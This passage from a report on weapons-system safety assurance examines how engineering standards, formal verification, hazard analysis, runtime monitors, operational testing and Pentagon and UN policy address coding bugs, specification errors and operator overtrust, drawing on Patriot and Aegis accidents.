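A weapon in automatic mode belongs in one of the first two rows, so its developers must analyse the code. In semi-automatic mode a person completes the command to fire, so developers might argue for the third row and skip that analysis. This is justified only if the crew have independent sources of information. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no data link and no Mode 1 codes, so it would not have met this condition. A crew that approves nearly every recommendation also provides little backup. If developers count on operators to catch errors, they may examine the code less closely, which makes overtrust more dangerous.

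The evidence consists of a log of hazards, the measures taken against each one and the test results. The standard ranks these measures from most to least effective, starting with removing the hazard through design and ending with procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone where people could die. The order to keep Patriot's launchers on standby was a procedure, so it falls in the least effective category.

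MIL-STD-882E can expose bad requirements, because engineers looking for hazards must consider the operating environment and the people who will use the system. But it cannot help with a hazard that nobody thinks of. A programme manager may also formally accept a high risk instead of paying for the required work. A 2023 briefing to the NDIA, an American defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning. The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has been working on its own approach. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) outlined it.

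### Code that meets its requirements

Civil aviation has a more detailed software standard, DO-178C, from December 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way to satisfy its requirements. EASA does the same for Europe in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

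A separate safety assessment gives each program a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers then show that the software's detailed requirements follow from those for the whole aircraft system, and that the finished code meets them. The evidence includes test results and links from each requirement to the code and tests. For Level A, developers must also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that gaps in coverage show where the tests need improving.

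In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that, to conclude that correct software is safe, the argument has to assume that another process has supplied adequate requirements. Developers who follow DO-178C may therefore implement bad requirements correctly. The standard is good at catching implementation defects but can miss specification errors entirely.

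Holloway and Graydon also found that the reasons for many of the standard's objectives are hard to recover. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why. This means that the objectives, though they may still work, draw largely on professional experience, and that nobody can convert "Level A" into a measured failure rate.

Even tests with full structural coverage would probably have missed the clock fault at Dhahran. Patriot's software converted clock time whenever it tracked a target, so a test lasting a few minutes would have run the faulty code. But the range gate had shifted by only 2.5 percent even after one hour, so the test would have passed.

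### What a proof would have caught at Dhahran

Static analysis examines code without running it. Some tools look for common mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Others try to prove that a program has a stated property for every possible input, which testing cannot do when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. A model checker, for example, searches the states a program can reach and, if it finds one that violates the property, reports the steps that lead there.

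These tools find real bugs in software that people have already reviewed and tested. *ESBMC* (2026) describes how a model checker found unreported defects in the reference program for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, after dozens of security engineers had reviewed the program. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Its researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. None of this software controlled weapons, but *Specula* looked for bugs in parts that exchange data at the same time, and a Patriot or Aegis program also has many such parts.

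Clock drift is harder to detect automatically because each calculation looks reasonable on its own. When asked whether static analysis could catch the Patriot fault, Mentré knew of no sound tool that would do so unaided (*Proving clock-drift related code (Patriot example)*, 2015). But once a person specifies the required accuracy, tools can prove whether the program stays within it. Marché and Ayad did this for a short program that repeatedly adds 0.1 seconds.

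If Skeel is right that Patriot's software mixed an old time conversion with a more accurate one, the calculated interval between two radar pulses could be wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth-of-a-second clock tick since the computer started.

| Property to prove | Result | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The old method multiplies the count by the stored value of 0.1 | Proved | No |
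| The interval is correct to within 0.03 seconds, for runs of up to 8 hours | Proved | No |
| The same, for runs of any length | Fails after about 8.7 hours | Yes |
| The interval is correct to within 0.001 seconds, for runs of up to 8 hours | Fails after about 17 minutes | Yes |

The second row is the dangerous case because the proof is valid but relies on the Army's mistaken assumption about short runs. In the last row, a stricter tolerance exposes the fault even though the engineer makes the same assumption.

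A proof gives very strong evidence that code has a stated property, but almost none that the property is the right one. *Granite* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a processor and lists what a reader must still take on trust, including about 700 lines defining what the processor should do, a model of the outside world and the core of the proof checker.

### Looking for bad requirements before an accident

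STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding unsafe requirements and interactions. It treats the system as a set of controllers, both people and machines, that give orders and receive feedback. Analysts first ask when a controller could create danger by failing to give a necessary order, giving an unsafe one, giving one too early or too late, or stopping or continuing one at the wrong time. They then ask why the controller might do so.

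McCarthy analyzed the loss of the Tornado using a related method designed for investigating accidents. His findings provide most of the information needed for an STPA of the unsafe action "fire at a friendly aircraft whose IFF is silent".

1. **Loss and hazard.** The loss is the death of a friendly crew. The hazard is that a battery engages a friendly aircraft within its range. Analysts cannot remove the aircraft from the battery's range, because both have to operate in the same area.
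2. **Controllers.** The battery's computer and crew control the shot. Battalion headquarters controls the battery's settings, the air wing checks the aircraft's equipment, and separate air and land commands plan where aircraft and batteries go.
3. **Unsafe action.** The crew or the computer fires at a friendly aircraft because its silence looks like evidence of a missile.
4. **Scenarios.** Analysts list the ways in which this could happen, including ways in which every person follows the rules.

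Each scenario then leads to a requirement:

| Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The transponder fails and the cockpit shows no warning | Warn of every failure; query each aircraft after take-off and whenever control of it passes to another unit |
| The transponder works but contains the wrong codes | Somebody other than the ground crew checks its replies |
| The battery lacks the codes for a second IFF mode | Check the codes before allowing the battery to operate |
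| The computer's criteria for a missile are too broad | Headquarters sends criteria for local threats, by voice if the data link is down |
| The air command knows where the aircraft is, but the battery does not | Provide a second source of identification |

The requirement about wrong codes addresses an error that ground tests can miss. As McCarthy points out, ground crews would presumably test a transponder with the codes they had just loaded, so the tester and the transponder could hold the same wrong codes and still match. A check after take-off would catch this, but such checks can fail too. A British missile unit regularly queried the Tornados as they left, yet it neither reported ZG710 nor logged a fault. Its own equipment may have failed, or its crew may not have queried the jet or noticed the missing reply.

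Analysts can also use STPA to find conflicts between requirements. For example, a rule against firing at any silent target without a second source of identification could save aircraft, but it would leave a battery that had lost its data link unable to defend itself against real anti-radiation missiles, which are always silent. STPA helps analysts see this tradeoff, but it can't determine how many missed missiles are acceptable for each aircraft saved.

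STPA produces a list of scenarios and requirements that other engineers can review, but it does not measure risk. It can miss any cause that analysts do not think to include in their scenarios, including a coding bug such as a faulty unit conversion. McCarthy wrote his thesis after the investigation, so it does not show whether STPA would have found the causes beforehand.

### Unsafe without a fault

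ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard first published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns danger that arises although nothing has broken. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the car or limit its use to deal with the known hazards, then use simulations and road tests to search for unknown ones. As evidence, they record the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, the changes they made and the tests that followed.

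The crash in Tempe shows why ISO 21448 is useful. A search for malfunctions would have found nothing, but engineers following the standard would have listed people crossing away from a crosswalk as a hazardous condition and would have had to show that the car handled it.

The standard has gaps when applied to weapons. It leaves malfunctions to another standard, ISO 26262, so a coding bug could fall outside the analysis. It also excludes cyberattacks. Its search for unknown situations works best when the surroundings do not react to the car, but an enemy who discovers a triggering condition will try to reproduce it.

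### Arguments about learned components

Developers cannot follow DO-178C in the usual way for a learned model, because its specification consists largely of examples. In 2021, University of York researchers published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which organises the evidence about such a model into an assurance case. Holloway and Graydon describe an assurance case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a property such as safety.

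AMLAS has six stages. For a version of the airbase gun that uses machine learning, engineers would first define what the model does within the weapon, such as labelling tracks for the firing program. They would then turn a safety requirement for the gun into requirements for the model, including a maximum rate of jets labelled as rockets and the conditions in which that limit must hold. The third stage covers the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The fourth covers training. In the fifth, engineers test the model on data its developers did not use. In the sixth, they check that it still works inside the real gun, with the gun's own radar and computer.

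AMLAS addresses the main weakness of learned systems because someone must defend a choice at each stage that might otherwise stay hidden. A reviewer can ask, for example, why the training data include no low-flying jets. But an argument can be complete on paper and still depend on a false assumption. Dealing with every identified hazard does not show that the gun is safe if engineers missed a serious one. AMLAS also relies on engineers' judgement about how much evidence is enough.

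Aviation also lacks settled standards for machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324, its planned machine learning standard, as under development. EASA has proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA, calls for new AI-specific standards and more research on how to monitor systems while they run.

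### Covering conditions and searching for failures

Testers need to know which conditions they have covered. Suppose the gun may face ten types of aircraft from eight directions, in six kinds of weather, at five heights and with four levels of jamming. That makes 9,600 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of conditions, such as each aircraft in each kind of weather, with perhaps a hundred tests. Their evidence of coverage is a table of the combinations they tried and the results.

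Testing conditions in pairs may not be enough. Ngu and colleagues' detectors, for example, performed much better in one mixture of bad weather than in another. Coverage also depends on which conditions testers list, so they can reach 100 percent without testing smoke if they leave it off the list.

In adversarial tests, engineers search for inputs that make the model fail. These tests work well for showing that a weakness exists, as Woo and Lee did with their printed patterns. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the enemy may try a method that the testers did not. Some tools can prove that no change below a chosen size will alter a model's answer for a particular image, but a crew can cover its vehicle with a pattern that exceeds that size.

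### Monitors that restrict a model

A runtime monitor checks a learned component while it operates and restricts it outside its tested range. For the gun, an ordinary program could block automatic fire if a track's speed or height fell outside that range, and leave the decision to the crew. Engineers can test such a simple program far more thoroughly than the learned component, or even prove it correct. They should also log every intervention so they know how often the weapon leaves its tested range.

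The Tempe crash offers some evidence for independent safeguards, since Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have prevented it. Waymo's practice of slowing its cars near possible construction zones is less encouraging, because some cars still entered closed lanes. They may not have detected the closures, and a restriction has no effect if the monitor doesn't detect when it should apply.

A monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the model wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 5,000 as a rocket, and the monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous errors. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the model's errors, one friendly aircraft in 50,000 would be mislabeled without being caught. But if both rely on the same radar and the monitor misses 60 percent of the model's actual errors, the rate would be about one in 8,300. A monitor that checks only speed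 and height would also miss a misleading pattern painted on a vehicle.

Some of the most useful monitors might check the equipment rather than the target. A rule that blocked automatic fire at possible aircraft unless two sources of identification were working would have flagged the problem on the Gettysburg. It would have been less useful for the Tornado, because Patriot had already labelled that aircraft as a missile.

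### What a clean test can show

Test results can support a claim about a failure rate, but only up to a limit. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives

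*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A test with 3,000 trials and no failures therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but not a much stronger claim.

| Rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
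| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

MIL-STD-882E generally treats an accident as "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million. If each engagement counted as a trial, testers would need about three million engagements without a failure to show that a weapon met this threshold. In 2003, Patriot destroyed about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. Even showing in advance that the rate would be no worse than this would have taken roughly 60,000 flights without such a loss.

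Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but the bound applies only to the simulated world. Trials must also be independent. If testers record 1,000 radar tracks from each of 30 flights, and the tracks from each flight tend to succeed or fail together, they have closer to 30 trials than 30,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 percent. Retraining the model also restarts the count, unless engineers can show that retraining has not changed the behaviour they tested.

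The limit applies when tests are the only evidence. An engineer who can prove that a hand-written program compares speeds correctly does not need to test it at thousands of speeds. This is an advantage of ordinary code over learned models, for which such proofs usually cover only narrow properties.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The bound also assumes that each condition occurs about as often in the trials as it will in use. An enemy who adapts can make this assumption false even if the weapon stays the same.

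Suppose the learned gun misses half of all rockets that make a particular turn, and that one rocket in 50,000 makes that turn by chance. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. A test of 30,000 representative rockets has a 74 percent chance of finding no failures, and the testers can then correctly report a rate below one in 10,000. If the enemy discovers the weakness and programs every rocket to make the turn, the gun will miss half of them.

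The test measured an average over many conditions, but the enemy looks for the worst one. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 in each of the gun's 9,600 combinations of conditions, testers would need about 288 million trials without a failure. Even then, the combinations they tested might not include the turn.

The 3/*n* bound is more useful for friendly aircraft, whose pilots are not trying to deceive the gun. Testers can record these aircraft in normal flight and use the tracks to estimate how often the gun will misclassify them as rockets. The enemy can still influence this rate by jamming IFF or flying close to friendly aircraft, so the estimate applies only while conditions stay similar to those in the tests. During the war, engineers would have to keep comparing new tracks with the tested ones and restrict automatic fire when the two begin to differ.

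## Weapons policy, operational testing and operator training

Engineering standards set out what evidence developers should collect about a weapon. Weapons policy specifies who must examine that evidence before the weapon enters service, and how the armed forces must test and train its operators. The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, addresses coding bugs, specification errors and operator overtrust. It is weakest on overtrust, because it requires training and clear displays but does not require anyone to measure how often crews approve a wrong target.

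### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, Patriot is autonomous in its automatic mode and semi-autonomous in its semi-automatic mode.

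The directive defines "failure" broadly enough to include coding errors, poor interaction between people and machines, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. It asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but does not give a number. Its main duties correspond to the three kinds of failure as follows:

| Duty | Failure it mainly addresses | Earlier case it fits |
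|---|---|---|
| Verify the hardware and software | Implementation defect | Patriot's clock at Dhahran |
| Test realistically against an enemy who adapts | Specification error | Patriot's broad criteria for missiles |
| Show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | Specification error | The order to bring launchers to "ready" |
| Give clear feedback on the system's status | Specification error and overtrust | The faulty IFF on the Gettysburg |
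| Train operators in the system's limits | Overtrust | Patriot's "rote drills" |
| Watch for changes in conditions and test again | Specification error | Long running times at Dhahran |

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise hours before the weapon fires by deciding where and when to switch on an automatic mode. It does not require a human operator in the loop, as the defence website War on the Rocks points out, but officials often describe it as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

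### The senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that crews can understand the controls. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Patriot's shift from countering aircraft in Europe to countering Scud missiles in the Gulf looks like such a change.

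However, Patriot would normally be exempt from this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage objects rather than people. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons. The review would therefore probably not have covered Patriot or Aegis, the systems involved in the best-documented accidents with American automated weapons. The directive's requirements for testing, interfaces and training still apply to both systems.

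Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. It also criticises a waiver that the deputy secretary of defense can grant in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the review, not the testing, but the review is most valuable when the need is urgent. If Skeel is right about Dhahran, programmers hurrying to adapt Patriot for the Gulf created the fatal fault by changing only part of the code.

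### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim of the order, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. The 3 September deadline passed without any widely reported new version, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

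The worry about testing is reasonable, but a yearly review could also help. An army that learns in one war that its criteria were too broad should not have to wait ten years to change the rules for the next weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a revision had helped.

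Analysts also disagree about how much the definitions need to change. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out targeting software such as Maven. CSIS would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead. CSIS's approach fits the Minab strike better, because the missile apparently hit the building planners had chosen, and the error was in the information that led them to choose it.

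Britain's Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI throughout the armed forces, not only in weapons. It builds on five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their projects, and each major part of the Ministry of Defence must have a senior officer responsible for AI.

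| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Software like Maven, which recommends targets | Unclear | Covered |
| Hand-written rules like those in Patriot | Covered | May fall outside, if they do not count as AI |
| Coding bugs | Verification of hardware and software | Reliability |
| Specification errors | Realistic tests, interfaces, monitoring | Reliability, and assessment of harm |
| Overtrust | Training and feedback on the system's status | Understanding |

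The British scope is better suited to decision-support systems and the American one to conventional air defence. Neither policy would help much if officials treated its requirements as a formality.

### Why ordinary crews find different faults

In an operational test, ordinary crews use a weapon in conditions as close to war as testers can arrange. Developmental tests come earlier and mostly check the weapon against its requirements, often with engineers at the controls. An engineer who knows that a system should run for only a few hours will probably restart it on time. Soldiers may leave it running for days, as they did at Dhahran, because nobody told them not to. They may also misunderstand an order or trust a label that the system's designer would have questioned. Operational tests therefore reveal specification errors and overtrust that can be missed in a laboratory.

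Tests had already exposed Patriot's misclassifications before 2003, but test findings protect people only if someone is required to act on them. Tests also need to be realistic. The Aegis tests that GAO criticised in 1988 used predictable attacks, so they showed little about how a crew would respond to a surprise.

Overtrust is difficult to observe in a normal test because the machine has to make a mistake first. Suppose a system mislabels one friendly aircraft in 5,000 as a missile, and a test includes 500 friendly aircraft. The chance that the crew will see even one wrong label is

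1 − (4,999/5,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A crew that approves everything will still look faultless in more than nine tests out of ten. Testers can address this by inserting wrong labels themselves. If 20 crews each face two wrong labels and together approve eight of the 40, the estimated acceptance rate is 20 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 36 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to distinguish a crew that checks the labels from one that does not. Measuring the machine's own error rate would take thousands of tracks.

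Testers would need to hide the wrong labels among many correct ones over long shifts. If crews expect a trick, the test will measure how they behave when they are suspicious.

After any weapon's first operational test, the directive requires testers to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, whether or not the weapon uses AI. This check matters most for learned systems, because retraining can have side effects. For systems that use AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. As with all verification, a model can pass the robustness check by meeting a bad requirement. The directive also calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for everything except the AI. For the AI, it calls for them only to put the Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy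 into practice.

More detailed guidance followed in DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approves the test plans for major weapons and judges whether the tests were realistic enough. The armed services run most of the tests themselves. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. He also said the change would save more than $300 million a year and help deliver weapons faster. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called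 the cuts reckless and warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes.

Hegseth has a point that two layers of testers can duplicate work. But DOT&E is meant to duplicate some of it, because a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has a strong interest in passing it. DOT&E can also publish findings that a service might prefer to keep private, such as DOT&E's criticism of Patriot training.

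The effect of the cuts on safety will be hard to measure. Fewer critical reports could mean better weapons or fewer people looking for faults, and a fault that a smaller office misses may stay hidden until a war. Fairer measures would be the number of programmes that still get a full operational test with ordinary crews, and the number of faults found in service that an earlier test could have revealed. The cuts came a year before the order to speed up the directive, so the remaining staff will have less time for each system if more weapons arrive at once.

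### Which remedies for overtrust have evidence

Armed forces can try to reduce overtrust by changing how crews train, what they see, where they can intervene and how long they have to decide. The evidence is strongest for giving crews more time to decide when engaging aircraft.

**Decision time.** In the 1995 simulation that UPI described, a minute's wait made fratricide much less likely, but missiles may not allow such a delay. Suppose a radar detects an object 80 kilometres away and the crew must fire before it comes within 20 kilometres. The crew has this long to decide:

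(80,000 − 20,000) / speed in metres per second

A crew has 240 seconds to respond to an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second from about 60 kilometres away, but only 35 seconds for a ballistic missile at 1,700 metres per second. If software labels a jet as a missile, the crew may act as if they have 35 seconds when they have 240. A countdown based on the object's measured speed, whatever its label, could let them use the full 240 seconds. This would be cheap to test in a simulator. It would help less when the false track itself moves like a missile, as Postol thinks happened before the F/A-18 shootdown.

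In training with deliberate errors, instructors would insert false missile tracks into drills and afterwards show crews which ones they had approved. The evidence for this is indirect. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more hidden software defects after seeing their results, but they were checking short programs and were in no danger. The benefit may also fade once a crew has spent months with a reliable machine, so the drills would need repeating. Scoring would need to count missed missiles as well as wrongful shots, or crews could get a perfect result by never firing. The Navy's training initiatives after the Gettysburg shootdown are recent, and the Navy has not published evidence that they reduced overtrust.

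**Displays of basis and confidence.** The evidence on whether these displays help operators is mixed, since explanations can help people judge advice or simply persuade them to accept it. Showing the basis for a label seems more promising than showing a confidence score. In the Tornado's case, such a display might have read "descending towards you, no IFF reply", and the Patriot crew might have noticed that this also described a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

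A confidence score can mislead even when the model behind it is good. Imagine a classifier whose engineers trained and calibrated it on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft. When it reports 90 percent confidence in a missile, the evidence is nine times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. In a war like that of 2003, with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the odds that the object really is a missile are

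9 × (9 / 41,000) ≈ 0.002

That is about one chance in 500. The crew would see "90%" on the screen and fire. Designers can correct the score for how common missiles are, but they have to estimate this before the war and update the estimate during it.

Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few ways to intervene in an engagement. A better design might let them confirm the target, release the launcher and abort the missile as separate steps. So far this is mainly a recommendation drawn from accidents. Extra steps can also do harm, because each one takes time and adds a command that can be misunderstood, as happened in 2003 when commanders kept Patriot's launchers on standby. Testing against the directive's requirement to show what the operator does and what the system will do would reveal such problems if the test crews were tired and had not designed the controls.

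### Does human approval protect anyone?

Critics argue that human approval protects little if crews lack time or independent information. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) warns that automation bias can make human decisions merely "nominal". The 2003 shootdowns support this objection. The crew that shot down the Tornado had full authority to hold fire, but almost no independent information to check the computer's classification against.

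Much depends on information. Suppose a system produces 41 false missile alarms and nine real ones during a war, and a person must approve each shot.

| Crew | Wrongful shots | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every alarm | 41 | 0 |
| Has only the label and rejects half the alarms out of general distrust | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Has independent evidence, and rejects 80% of false alarms and 2% of real ones | 8.2 | 0.2 |

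The crew in the second row is sceptical but cannot tell true alarms from false ones, so it lets missiles through at the same rate as it avoids wrongful shots. Telling that crew to "exercise judgement" would achieve nothing. The crew in the third row does much better on both counts because it has information the computer did not use.

The objection is right about approval under bad conditions, but removing the person would not necessarily be safer, and would produce the case in the first row. It would be better to improve the conditions for judgement by giving crews a working data link, a second way to identify aircraft, an accurate report of which equipment has failed, and commanders who will not punish them for holding fire. West Point cadets, who had a clear picture and a guide to check it against, rejected most of the wrong advice they received.

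A crew does not have a minute to think about a ballistic missile that will arrive in half a minute. In such cases, developers should not count the operator's approval as a safeguard when they decide how thoroughly to test the code. Human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide where automatic mode may operate, for how long and against what. Commanders can also get this decision wrong, for example by switching on automatic fire against missiles beneath a busy flight path. That is a specification error made before any operator starts work, and commanders have far more time to avoid it than a crew has to assess an incoming missile.

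### International talks on automation bias

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 draft of their expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It also called for realistic simulations, training in the weapon's limitations, understandable interfaces, and limits on the targets, area and duration of autonomous operation.

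The line on automation bias is an advance because it treats overtrust as a danger separate from biased data. But it gives no way to judge whether a state has done enough. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the line and asked states to discuss where the risk arises and which measures would prevent it.

The draft's definition makes that question harder because it covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It would apparently exclude a Patriot crew that approves each shot, or an officer who approves targets from Lavender, although it is easiest to see people act on a wrong output when they approve a machine's choice. The line would still apply to someone who supervises an automatic mode and fails to stop it, and to a commander who trusts the weapon enough to switch it on.

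An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records states still arguing over the draft's wording in the group's last week. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" in the paragraphs on bias. Australia and Mexico wanted the text to specify "realistic" simulations, while Britain proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might sometimes be enough. The Australian and Mexican wording is more useful against specification errors, because a simulation built on the designers' assumptions tends to confirm them. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the provisions on bias, predictability and accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules, and ICRC (2026) wanted those talks to start in 2027.

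The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. When presenting the report, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described "risk mitigation measures" in general terms and did not mention automation bias.

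On 21 November, governments agreed to start discussing options for regulating autonomous weapons. *Killer robots* (NPR, 2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) treats this as progress after 13 years of discussion, while *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) describes the effort as having "run aground". Both descriptions are fair, because states can now suggest rules but have made no firm commitment to adopt any. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.
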